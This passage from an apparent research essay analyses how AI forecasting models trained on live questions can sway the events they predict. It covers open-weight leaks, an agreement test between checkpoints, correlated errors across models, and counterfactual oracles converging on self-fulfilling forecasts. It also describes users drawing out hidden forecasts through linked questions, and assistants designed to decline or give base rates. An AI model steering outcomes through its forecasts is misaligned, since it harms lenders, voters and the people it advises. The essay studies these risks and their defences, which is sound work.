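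OpenForecaster-8B and the *Future-as-Label* model were trained on past questions, so publishing them did not reveal any scored forecasts on open questions. If a developer continued training them on live questions while people still used the public copies, those copies would become a way for forecasts to affect the outcome.

### Why open weights defeat an embargo

An embargo controls access only to the stored forecasts. Suppose a laboratory trains on live questions, keeps its forecasts secret, and publishes the weights from day 5 during day 6. A trader who downloads the weights can write out the question about the retailer, add the morning's news, and get an answer close to the secret forecast. The trader doesn't need access to the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory has no record of the query. If the model were available only through the laboratory's own interface, the laboratory could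 at least refuse certain questions or shut down the service.

A developer also cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Featherless hosts OpenForecaster-8B for its customers, and another user has published a compressed version with 547 downloads a month, according to Mixpeek's *OpenForecaster 8B i1 GGUF*. Those copies would still work if Chandak and colleagues deleted their original files.

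A few hundred downloads a month is a small audience, and the download count doesn't measure how many people ask about open events. A route with a slope near 1 still contributes little to k if almost nobody relevant uses it. But a checkpoint's reach can grow without the developer's knowledge, for example if a lender builds the weights into its credit software.

Keeping the weights private may not be enough if the developer publishes everything else. Chandak and colleagues estimate that their final training run took about 1,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. A well-funded trading firm could use the same code, data and base model to train a similar model.

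### The agreement test

An auditor can estimate the slope by comparing the two checkpoints' answers directly:

1. Collect several hundred questions that the pipeline will not score. The questions that *FutureWorld* drops in its daily resampling would be suitable. Some are near-duplicates of scored questions, so the answers should stay private until those resolve.
2. Put each question to the scored checkpoint and the public one with the same prompt and evidence, several times each, and average the answers.
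3. Get a reference forecast for each question from a source that descends from neither checkpoint, such as an unrelated model that reads the same evidence. The reference stands in for the baseline probability b.
4. Subtract the reference from both answers. Call the scored checkpoint's difference x and the public checkpoint's difference y.
5. Regress y on x. The slope is the sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) divided by the sum of (x − mean x)².

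Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Question | Reference | Scored | Public | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Both means are zero, so the slope is the sum of the products of x and y divided by the sum of the squares of x, which is 0.080 / 0.100 = 0.8. In the retailer example, the credit software would then contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 to k instead of 0.10.

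Step 4 matters because any two informed forecasters agree to some extent. If the public model had returned the reference forecasts, regressing its raw answers on the scored ones would give a slope of 0.5. After the subtraction, the slope would correctly be 0, because such a model shares none of the scored model's departures from the reference.

The formula for k uses a causal slope, but the regression measures only agreement between the models' answers. A causal reading is plausible for two checkpoints of one run, because changing the weights they both descend from would change both sets of answers. This reasoning does not cover anything the scored model learned after the public copy split off. If the public model has a different ancestry, the agreement may not be causal, and the test can then overstate the influence.

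Lightning Rod Labs' *foresight 32b beats frontier llms on live polymarket predictions* describes a comparison that would supply much of the data. In July 2025, the company ran its forecaster and the base model on the same open Polymarket questions, but its aim was to compare their performance.

### What can distort the slope

Sampling noise makes two checkpoints look less alike than they are. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter model twice, and its answers differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each was the median of five samples. If that noise is roughly bell-shaped, it would reduce the slope of 0.8 in the example to about 0.70. If the scored model typically departed from the reference by only 5 percentage points, the noise would cut the slope by more than half.

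To correct for this, the auditor can run the scored checkpoint twice and regress one run on the other. Without noise the slope would be 1. If the slope is 0.88, dividing 0.70 by 0.88 recovers the 0.8.

Noise in the reference has the opposite effect, because subtracting the same random error from both sides makes them more correlated. Duan found that, on one base model, the average correlation between a new run's gains and those of a checkpoint from another group fell from 0.52 with a shared baseline to 0.37 when each side had its own baseline sample. An auditor should therefore generate the reference twice and subtract a different run from each checkpoint's answers. The self-comparison needs separate reference runs too.

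The prompt can change which questions two checkpoints agree on. Huang and Cai compared plain speaker labels with each model's own chat format. The patterns of yielding under the two formats correlated at 0.72 or more for 11 of 17 released models, but at 0.18 to 0.54 for the other six. An auditor should repeat the test with the prompt used in deployment.

Search tools can make unrelated models look alike. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved towards the crowd's forecast once it could see market prices. The first test should therefore use fixed evidence without prices, to isolate similarities that come from the models' weights. A second test with each system's real tools estimates the forecasts the public receives.

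The sample should also consist mainly of contested questions like the ones in training. Most Polymarket questions have prices very close to 0 or 1, as Lightning Rod Labs points out, often because the event is effectively settled. The checkpoints have little room to differ from the reference on such questions, so most of the variation is noise.

### Remedies and their costs

A developer can delay releasing checkpoints until the forecast questions have resolved, but this keeps the newest model from the public, and it is easy to set the delay too short. In *FutureWorld*, the day-5 forecasts are graded half an hour after the model has forecast the next 500 questions. Publishing the day-5 weights then would give the public a near-copy of the scored model while those questions are still open. To avoid this, the developer has to hold back every trained checkpoint until the run has stopped and its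 last question has resolved. That takes little more than a week for an eight-day run on next-day questions, but at least three months with 90-day questions. A company that trains continuously could never release a checkpoint under this rule unless it ended a run.

**Publishing only the base model** takes no extra training, and in many cases the base model is already public, but its forecasts are worse. The *Future-as-Label* base model has a Brier score of 0.2472 on Metaculus, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Training also cut its calibration error from 0.2175 to 0.1042. Users of the base model get none of this improvement, and if they act on its larger errors, those errors can affect outcomes too. The base model also exposes the habits that the scored model inherited from it, so the agreement test is still necessary.

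**Retraining from a different base.** The developer keeps the scored model private and trains a second forecaster for the public from a different base model, using only past questions. Chandak and colleagues show that this can work. Their data also improved models from the Llama and Gemma families, and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. This requires a second training run, about 1,000 processor-hours at their scale, plus any experiments needed to adapt the recipe. Including experiments, they used roughly 20,000 hours in total. Given Duan's correlation of 0.25 between base models, the change of base would probably separate the two forecasters only partly, and training them on the same questions and news may raise the correlation. The developer would need to run the agreement test before release, while it can still change the base or training data if the slope is high.

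## Similar answers from other models

Even if a developer separates its own checkpoints, a competitor's assistant may give lenders much the same answer about the retailer. That answer counts towards k only if the developer's model helped shape it. Most published research measures only how closely models agree, not whether one influenced another.

### How alike models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face,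 they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 on Hugging Face. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Such high agreement is hard to explain unless the models share an ancestor or one copies the other, whereas 60% agreement has many possible explanations.

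One of these is that some questions are harder than others, or have a particularly tempting wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for difficulty. The unexplained correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, because the method attributed every shared mistake to question difficulty. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. The agreement test has a similar weakness, because if the reference model shares a habit with both checkpoints, subtracting its forecasts hides that habit.

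An auditor therefore needs a reference model that works differently from the checkpoints, but developers often don't disclose a model's ancestry. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a measure that needs only a model's text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how much smaller the answers became when compressed together instead of separately, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They corrected for length and for how often each character occurs. In all ten families of benchmarks, pairs of models with fewer shared patterns tended to give the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation between how much a pair's patterns differed and how often the two models gave the same wrong answer was −0.216, after controlling for accuracy and similarity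 of meaning. That correlation is too weak to certify that two models are independent, but the measure could help an auditor choose between candidate reference models.

### Agreement between forecasts

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. This doesn't work for yes-or-no forecasts, because each question has only one wrong answer and two wrong models always agree. An auditor has to compare the models' probabilities instead.

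*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from seven models, each from a different company, for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Before each match, the models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, but part of that only reflects differences in strength between the teams. The gain from averaging the seven forecasts is a better measure of their similarity. Averaging improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the average single model. This gain equals the models' mean squared distance from the average forecast, summed over the three results, so two models typically differed by about 6 percentage points on each result.

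Shared search results may account for some of the agreement. The models' explanations mentioned betting odds or markets 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by collecting the research in advance and putting it into fixed prompts. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4's forecasts were further away, as were those of an open OpenAI model that the researchers had trained to forecast by reinforcement learning. This may mean that forecasting training moves a model away from the public assistants. But the paper doesn't report the same model's forecasts before training, so the distance could also come from its base model.

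Combining forecasters helps little if they always make the same mistakes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 1,121 pairs drawn from 70 language-model forecasters, sorted into 16 groups. In 11 groups, some weighted combination of two weaker models did at least as well as the strongest model. Better calibration of the individual models could not generally explain the gains, so the weaker models must have had partly different information or made partly different mistakes.

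### Spiro's 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) seems to be the most directly relevant study of shared forecasting errors. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received each question's title and background text and replied with a single probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast and calculated how strongly these errors correlated between models.

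The average correlation was 0.77. Some of the models may have known the answers from their training data, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average on the remaining 414 was 0.78. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

The models were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. Their Brier scores were 0.183 for GPT-4o, 0.161 for Claude and 0.182 for Gemini, while the crowd scored 0.084. All three also overestimated how often events would happen, GPT-4o by an average of 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14.

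### Why the errors correlate so strongly

An error of this kind contains the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters know that an event has a probability of 0.5, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They have nothing in common except the correct probability. If the event happens, both forecasts are about 0.5 too low, and if it doesn't, both are about 0.5 too high. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's own noise adds 0.01. The correlation is therefore

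0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, reports the same figure, a correlation of 0.96, for a very different situation. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls on 24 large American stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" about 97% of the time. Their errors were correlated because identical calls are right or wrong together. Days with a "hold" recommendation are excluded, which removes some of the disagreement. So a correlation of 0.96 can come from near-identical answers or from independent noise.

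Spiro's figures also show how far the models' forecasts were apart. The difference between two models' errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels:

(p₁ − y) − (p₂ − y) = p₁ − p₂

The Brier scores, average errors and correlations together give the root-mean-square difference for each pair:

| Pair | Correlation of errors | Difference between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
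| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.822 | 25 percentage points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.748 | 29 percentage points |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.742 | 29 percentage points |

The models' forecasts for the same company were so far apart that two lenders who asked different models could easily have made different decisions. "A single oracle with noise" describes such forecasts poorly unless the noise is very large.

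But the correlation is only partly an artefact. The models' errors had an average covariance of about 0.125. If the models had shared only the luck of the outcomes, the covariance could not exceed the variance in outcomes that even the crowd failed to predict, which is at most the crowd's Brier score of 0.084. Luck accounts for at most about two thirds of the covariance. The rest could come from a shared bias or a shared lack of information, since the models saw only a title and some background, while people on Metaculus could read the news.

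The average errors, which a correlation leaves out, are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models leaned towards "yes", and luck would mostly average out over 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) avoids luck by using estimation questions whose true answers are fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 such questions, hundreds of times each, so that random variation between answers averaged out too. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after they adjusted for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. They note that similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute to the correlation.

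### Which statistic to use

To find out whether two models share a disposition, an auditor can subtract a reference forecast from each model's forecast, instead of the outcome as in the agreement test, and correlate the differences. In the example with independent noise, the reference is 0.5 and the correlation falls from 0.96 to zero. Spiro could do this with the existing data, since every question also has a crowd forecast. The crowd forecast must date from the same time as the models' evidence, or the differences will reflect news that only the crowd had. As in the agreement test, errors in the reference would inflate the correlation.

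Some other statistics are less informative. *TimeSeek* (2026) finds correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's errors, ignoring their direction. Forecasts that were independent noise around 0.5 would give a correlation of zero, but models and the market still both make large errors whenever an event that everybody expected fails to happen.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests whether a forecast adds anything to the market price by finding the mix of the two that best predicts outcomes. On one set of questions from liquid markets, the best mix gave the language model about a third of the weight. A model's disagreement with the market can therefore be informative, and two good models may disagree with it in the same direction because both noticed something the price missed. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* splits forecasts into bias,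 information and noise, which might help to distinguish such shared insight from shared bias.

None of these statistics measures the causal slope that k requires. A developer could estimate it by experiment, for example by publishing its model's answers to a random half of a set of obscure questions. If a competitor's next model moves closer to the published answers than to the unpublished ones, the difference measures the influence.

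### Copying or reading the same sources

In the retailer example, the baseline probability of bankruptcy is 0.40, the developer's assistant and credit software both give a probability of 0.80, and k is 0.30, so the probability rises to 0.52. If lenders holding another 20% of the debt ask a competitor's assistant, which also gives 0.80, the same response of 0.5 adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.04 and brings the probability to 0.56.

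If the competitor's model reached 0.80 by reading the same accounts and news, its slope is zero and k remains 0.30. If this developer had trained its own model to answer 0.40 instead, the competitor's model would still have answered 0.80, and the retailer's risk would have been 0.44. But if the competitor distilled its model from this one and fully copied its disposition, the slope is 1 and k is 0.40. If the original model had then answered 0.40, the copy would have too, and the retailer's risk would have stayed at the baseline.

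An outside observer would see the same answers and the same risk of 0.56 in both cases. The remedies differ because, in the first case, only the competitor can remove the extra four points.

Distillation is the clearest way for one model to change another. A competitor can also train on web text that contains the first model's answers, or let its own model find them through a search. A distilled model learns from a particular version of the original, so updating the original tonight doesn't change a model that a competitor distilled last year. Models can also give similar answers because of common causes, such as the same news, the same betting odds and similar training methods. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes part of the similarity it measured to preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. Two companies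 that adopt this method separately may get similar models without either influencing the other.

Even a competitor with a slope of zero changes what a hidden forecast should be. If none of this developer's systems gave anyone information about the retailer, the competitor would still give its lenders a forecast of 0.80, and the probability would be 0.44. A well-trained hidden forecast would therefore be 0.44 rather than the baseline of 0.40. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about a second oracle applies here, and the problem is worse when the competitor trains in the same way.

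### Two laboratories that hide their own answers

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but takes into account that people will see the other's. If one oracle's answer is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when people hear it, the other predicts how the world will react to it, the first adjusts to that prediction, and so on. The oracles can settle only on a fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the pair searches for one, which hiding the answers was supposed to prevent.

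How harmful this is depends on how people react. Suppose the probability of a sharp price rise this quarter is 0.30 if nobody hears a forecast. If publishing a forecast moves that probability a fixed fraction of the way from 0.30 towards the forecast, the two oracles end up back at 0.30 and the search does no damage. The retailer's forecasts returned to the baseline in the same way under repeated retraining.

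Now suppose that buyers ignore forecasts below 0.50 but stockpile chips when any laboratory publishes a higher one, which raises the probability to 0.80. Each laboratory hides a random 10% of its answers and trains only on those. When OpenAI hides its answer, DeepMind's is still public nine times in ten. If DeepMind's answer is above 0.50, the probability that OpenAI's oracle learns is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75.

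DeepMind's oracle learns 0.75 for the same reason. Both forecasts look well calibrated on the hidden questions, and neither laboratory has rewarded a published answer. A laboratory with no competitor would have learned 0.30. Two laboratories that both start below 0.50 would also learn 0.30, so the same chip market can produce either forecast depending on where training begins. Training fits each model to outcomes that the other has influenced, so neither model needs to reason about the other.

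The problem gets worse as more laboratories run oracles. With n oracles, each one's answer depends on the other n − 1, and hiding a single oracle's answer hardly changes what people are told. Something similar can happen inside one company. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again, which reveals the hidden view before the outcome is known.

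### One random draw for everyone

A commenter in an earlier forum discussion of counterfactual oracles traced the problem to each group deciding separately, at random, when to hide an answer. Each oracle then learns from episodes that the other oracles have influenced. The groups could avoid this by using the same random numbers in the same way, so that they all hide their answers to the same questions.

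If three developers each hide 10% of their answers using separate draws, all three hide their answers to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of questions. A shared draw raises this to 10%. The table assumes 500 questions a day, as in *FutureWorld*, and the stockpiling buyers from the previous example.

| | Separate draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each developer hides | 10% | 10% |
| Questions on which all three are silent | 0.1% | 10% |
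| Such questions per day | One every two days | 50 |
| Hidden questions that another developer still answers | 99% | None |
| Forecast the oracles learn, if they start above 0.50 | 0.795 | 0.30 |

Developers could also make 10% of questions fully silent without coordinating, but each would have to hide about 46% of its answers. With a shared draw, they could hide only 2% and still get ten fully silent questions a day, twenty times as many as from separate draws at 10%.

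The developers wouldn't need to show each other their forecasts. They could agree on a label for each event and share a secret key. A program at each company would then use the label and the key to calculate whether to hide that event. If the developers published the key after the last question resolved, an auditor could check that everyone had hidden the right events.

Labelling the events would be harder. One developer may ask whether memory prices will rise by 10%, while another may ask whether the chip shortage will get worse. A forecast of a chipmaker's revenue would also reveal much of what a model predicts about prices. Hudson and Treutlein point out that logical connections between questions can leak hidden answers, so developers would have to hide whole groups of related events.

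Public assistants would have to follow the same draw. A user may ask about chip prices hours before the scored model makes its forecast, so developers would have to give the assistants the list of events to refuse questions about from the start. They would also have to keep the key from the scored models and stop those models from querying the assistants, whose refusals would reveal the draw.

A refusal has to last until the event resolves, which might take 90 days. Users would be annoyed and might switch to a company that quietly kept answering. Competition lawyers might also object to rivals agreeing to withhold a service, even for a random 2% of questions.

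Anyone outside the agreement weakens it. If a fourth company's assistant keeps answering and chip buyers listen to it, no question is completely free of AI influence, and the three members' models learn to predict a world that includes the fourth company's answers. The members' models would no longer learn from each other directly, but if the fourth company distilled its model from one of theirs, the feedback loop would continue through the copied model. Downloaded open-weight models cause the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein argue that only training on a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist would rule out these fixed points, and they know of no way to do that.

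## Users who ask the deployed model the same questions

People usually want to know the answers that a developer hides. The retailer's bankruptcy is worth scoring because it is uncertain and a lot of money depends on it, and lenders ask about it for the same reasons. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to rephrase a hidden question and ask it again. Those operators know which answers they have hidden, but users of a public assistant don't, so users will ask about the retailer without meaning to get around any safeguard.

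### Asking in other words

*Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, quotes a builder who finds that one model's responses to a reworded question are more alike than two different models' responses. This is one person's experience, but it is what we would expect if each model had a stable disposition.

A user can also learn the model's view from a different question whose answer depends on it. Suppose the retailer has a bond that will pay 100 if the company survives and 30 if it files for bankruptcy. Ignoring interest, a model that puts the probability of bankruptcy at h should value the bond at

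100(1 − h) + 30h = 100 − 70h.

At a disposition of 0.80 the bond is worth 44, and at the baseline of 0.40 it is worth 72. Anyone who hears "44" can calculate the 0.80 from it. If bondholders sell because of that answer, the price falls and the retailer finds it harder to borrow.

A supplier may ask only whether to ship goods to a retailer on credit. Let c be the cost of the goods as a share of their selling price, and assume that a bankrupt retailer pays nothing. The supplier gains 1 − c if the retailer survives and loses c if it fails, so shipping is profitable on average only if h is below 1 − c. One "no" reveals little about h, but if the assistant advises a supplier with costs of 10% to ship and a supplier with costs of 30% not to, its disposition h must lie between 0.70 and 0.90.

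| Question | Answer at a disposition of 0.80 | Answer at a disposition of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the retailer file for bankruptcy by 31 March? | 80% | 40% |
| Will it get past 31 March without filing? | 20% | 60% |
| What is its bond worth? | 44 | 72 |
| Should I ship on credit if the goods cost me half their price? | No | Yes |

A filter for the word "bankruptcy" would catch only the first of these questions. A real assistant may give a bond price that is inconsistent with its own forecast, which would lower the slope. An auditor can check for this by running the agreement test with linked questions and converting each answer back into a probability.

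### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. That total is a poor measure of reach, which counts only the people who can affect a particular event. For the retailer, those are mainly its lenders, perhaps a few dozen institutions. For an election, they are the voters, whom pollsters have surveyed.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. It found that 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide who to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, which found that only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. AP-NORC also counted people who only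 planned to use AI, and it asked about AI in general rather than just chatbots, which may explain much of the gap.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who ask AI to research their ballot and even to choose a candidate. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots do recommend candidates. These recommendations can affect an election, but they add to k only if they would change with the model's forecast. Training might raise the probability a model gives to a candidate winning without making it more likely to recommend that candidate, in which case the slope would be close to zero.

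Usage studies sort messages too coarsely to show how many users ask for forecasts. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that nearly half of users were asking for information to inform decisions. OpenAI defines "asking" as seeking any information or clarification, so the category includes questions about boiling eggs as well as questions about the retailer's loans. OpenAI's data also leave out enterprise accounts, which a bank's credit analysts would probably use. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did, but people who take part in a study of AI advisers may use chatbots more than most.

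### Why people might act on the answers

People have better reasons to trust AI forecasts than they had in 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

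Someone who asks an ordinary assistant probably gets a worse forecast. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four professionals beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best systems are usually frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process. A lender who asks the same model a quick question skips that process but may still trust the answer because of the bots' reputation.

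Greater accuracy does not necessarily increase a model's effect on the retailer, because the extra risk, k(h − b), depends on both the lenders' reaction and the model's error. If lenders reacted twice as strongly, k would rise from 0.30 to 0.60. If the model's error also halved, from 0.40 to 0.20, the extra risk would stay at 12 percentage points. This reasoning fails when an event has several self-consistent forecasts, as in the bank-run example, because even an accurate forecast can then help determine which one comes true.

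### Did human forecasters follow the models?

In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that AI answers had changed people's forecasts after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The study covers 179 Metaculus questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards a language model's forecast.

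It had moved slightly in that direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But a crowd that learns from the news will move towards the truth, and so towards any model that is often right. Spiro therefore included the outcome in a regression:

shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient of 0.023 means the crowd's forecast moved 2.3% of the way towards the model's, beyond what the outcome explains. If the model's forecast were 40 points above the crowd's, that would be a move of about one point. The effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

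The result is inconclusive, because Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd may have moved 7% of the way towards the model or not at all. Spiro suggests repeating the test with about 500 questions, which seems too few. With 179 questions, an effect must be about 0.063, or 2.7 times the observed effect, for an 80% chance of detection. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so the study would need about 1,300 questions to have the same chance of detecting the observed effect.

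The setting also made an effect unlikely. The Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. Metaculus combines forecasts with a median, which hardly changes if only a few people follow an AI. Forecasters also could not have consulted the systems that produced the model forecasts, because those systems were ones available in 2025 and Spiro's second measurement came just two or three months after ChatGPT's launch. If the models' training data included a question's outcome, their forecasts would be close to the truth, so the regression can't distinguish a crowd moving towards the model from one moving towards the truth.

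More recent evidence is anecdotal. A bot builder in *Programming Prescience* thinks AI-generated forecasts have affected community predictions so much that those predictions are no longer a reliable benchmark for testing bots.

Spiro's third study compared the subjects on which models and people overestimate probabilities. It sorted questions into five categories, such as health and technology, and calculated the average error in each. Before ChatGPT's launch, the models' and the crowd's errors had a correlation of 0.87 across the categories. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, although copying should have raised it. Each correlation is based on only five points, and the later period has eight technology questions and six health questions. A permutation test showed that the change could easily be due to chance.

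Spiro takes the first correlation as a sign that the models learned people's existing biases. If so, an AI answer could affect people without changing their forecasts. A lender who already overestimates the retailer's risk might have corrected the mistake after talking to a colleague, but instead asks an assistant with the same bias and refuses the loan. A study that measures whether people change their minds would miss this effect.

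### Trials of AI advice

Randomised trials give clearer evidence because participants are randomly assigned to talk to the model or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, finance or health topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while the control group read information cards. Everyone then rated the topic again and decided whether to commit to a related action, first in principle and then with money. Overall, the model changed beliefs and behaviour, although the results differed between topics and countries.

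These experiments show that conversations with a model can affect financial decisions, but they don't provide a response value for the retailer. The researchers told the model to argue for one side and, in one condition, to use manipulative techniques. An assistant that gives a lender a probability does neither, so its effect may be smaller. The control group also read cards that favoured one side, so the experiments measure how much more a conversation affects decisions than one-sided reading does. This could understate the effect of an answer on somebody who would otherwise have heard nothing.

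Akbulut and colleagues also review earlier trials, which measured only beliefs. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or the size of the model. A forecast with well-researched reasons may therefore be more persuasive than a number alone.

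An AI's answers can change users' decisions without changing the outcome. Suppose that 10% of voters ask an AI how to vote, roughly the share in the AP-NORC poll, and that its answer makes 5% of them (an invented figure) switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.5% of all voters switch, and the gap between the candidates changes by one percentage point. That is enough to defeat a candidate who was half a point ahead, but not one who was four points ahead. Most elections are won by more than a point, so a shift of this size would change the result of only a few.

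### Answering, declining or giving a base rate

A developer can change the information its public systems give users about a question while the pipeline is scoring that question. The table shows one policy applied to both the assistant and the credit software in the retailer example, where the baseline is 0.40, the model's disposition is 0.80 and k is 0.30.

| Policy | What the lenders hear | Probability of bankruptcy | k |
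|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Decline, and the lenders ask nobody else | Nothing | 0.40 | 0 |
| Decline, and the lenders get 0.80 from an independent competitor | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Give a fixed base rate of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0 |

If the lenders switch to a competitor, declining still protects the training process, because the outcome no longer depends on the developer's own model and training cannot reward that model for influencing it. But the retailer's risk is just as high as before. Hudson and Treutlein recognise that removing an oracle puts pressure on its users to find another system that can make the prediction.

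They suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. An assistant could do this by quoting a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 15% of retailers with comparable debts went bankrupt within a few months, the assistant would answer 15%, whatever probability the trained model would have given. This base rate differs from the baseline probability b, which is specific to this retailer. Lenders who hear 15% renew more loans, and the risk of bankruptcy falls to 0.325. A well-trained hidden forecast would then also be 0.325.

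This helps the retailer at the lenders' expense. They hear 15% for a company whose risk is more than twice as high, and some will make loans they later regret. The assistant should at least explain that the figure describes similar companies and isn't an assessment of this one. The developer must also take the base rates from historical records. If the trained model estimates them or chooses which companies count as similar, its disposition can affect the answers again. Hudson and Treutlein similarly warn about letting the oracle influence the choice of its replacement.

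An assistant could also discuss the retailer's finances without giving a probability. But the model would still choose which facts to mention, and the trials of voter persuasion suggest that facts are what persuade people. A pessimistic model might mention the overdue loans and leave out the new investor.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger arises when several answers are self-consistent, because an oracle that can choose among them can choose what happens. Heitzig does not consider influence itself a fault, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to inform what they do.

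Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle answers 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and an answer of 0.9 likewise makes it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, but a small disturbance would push the chance of success away from it. The evidence about the startup doesn't favour any of the three answers, so an oracle that reports one of them is making a decision about the founder's future.

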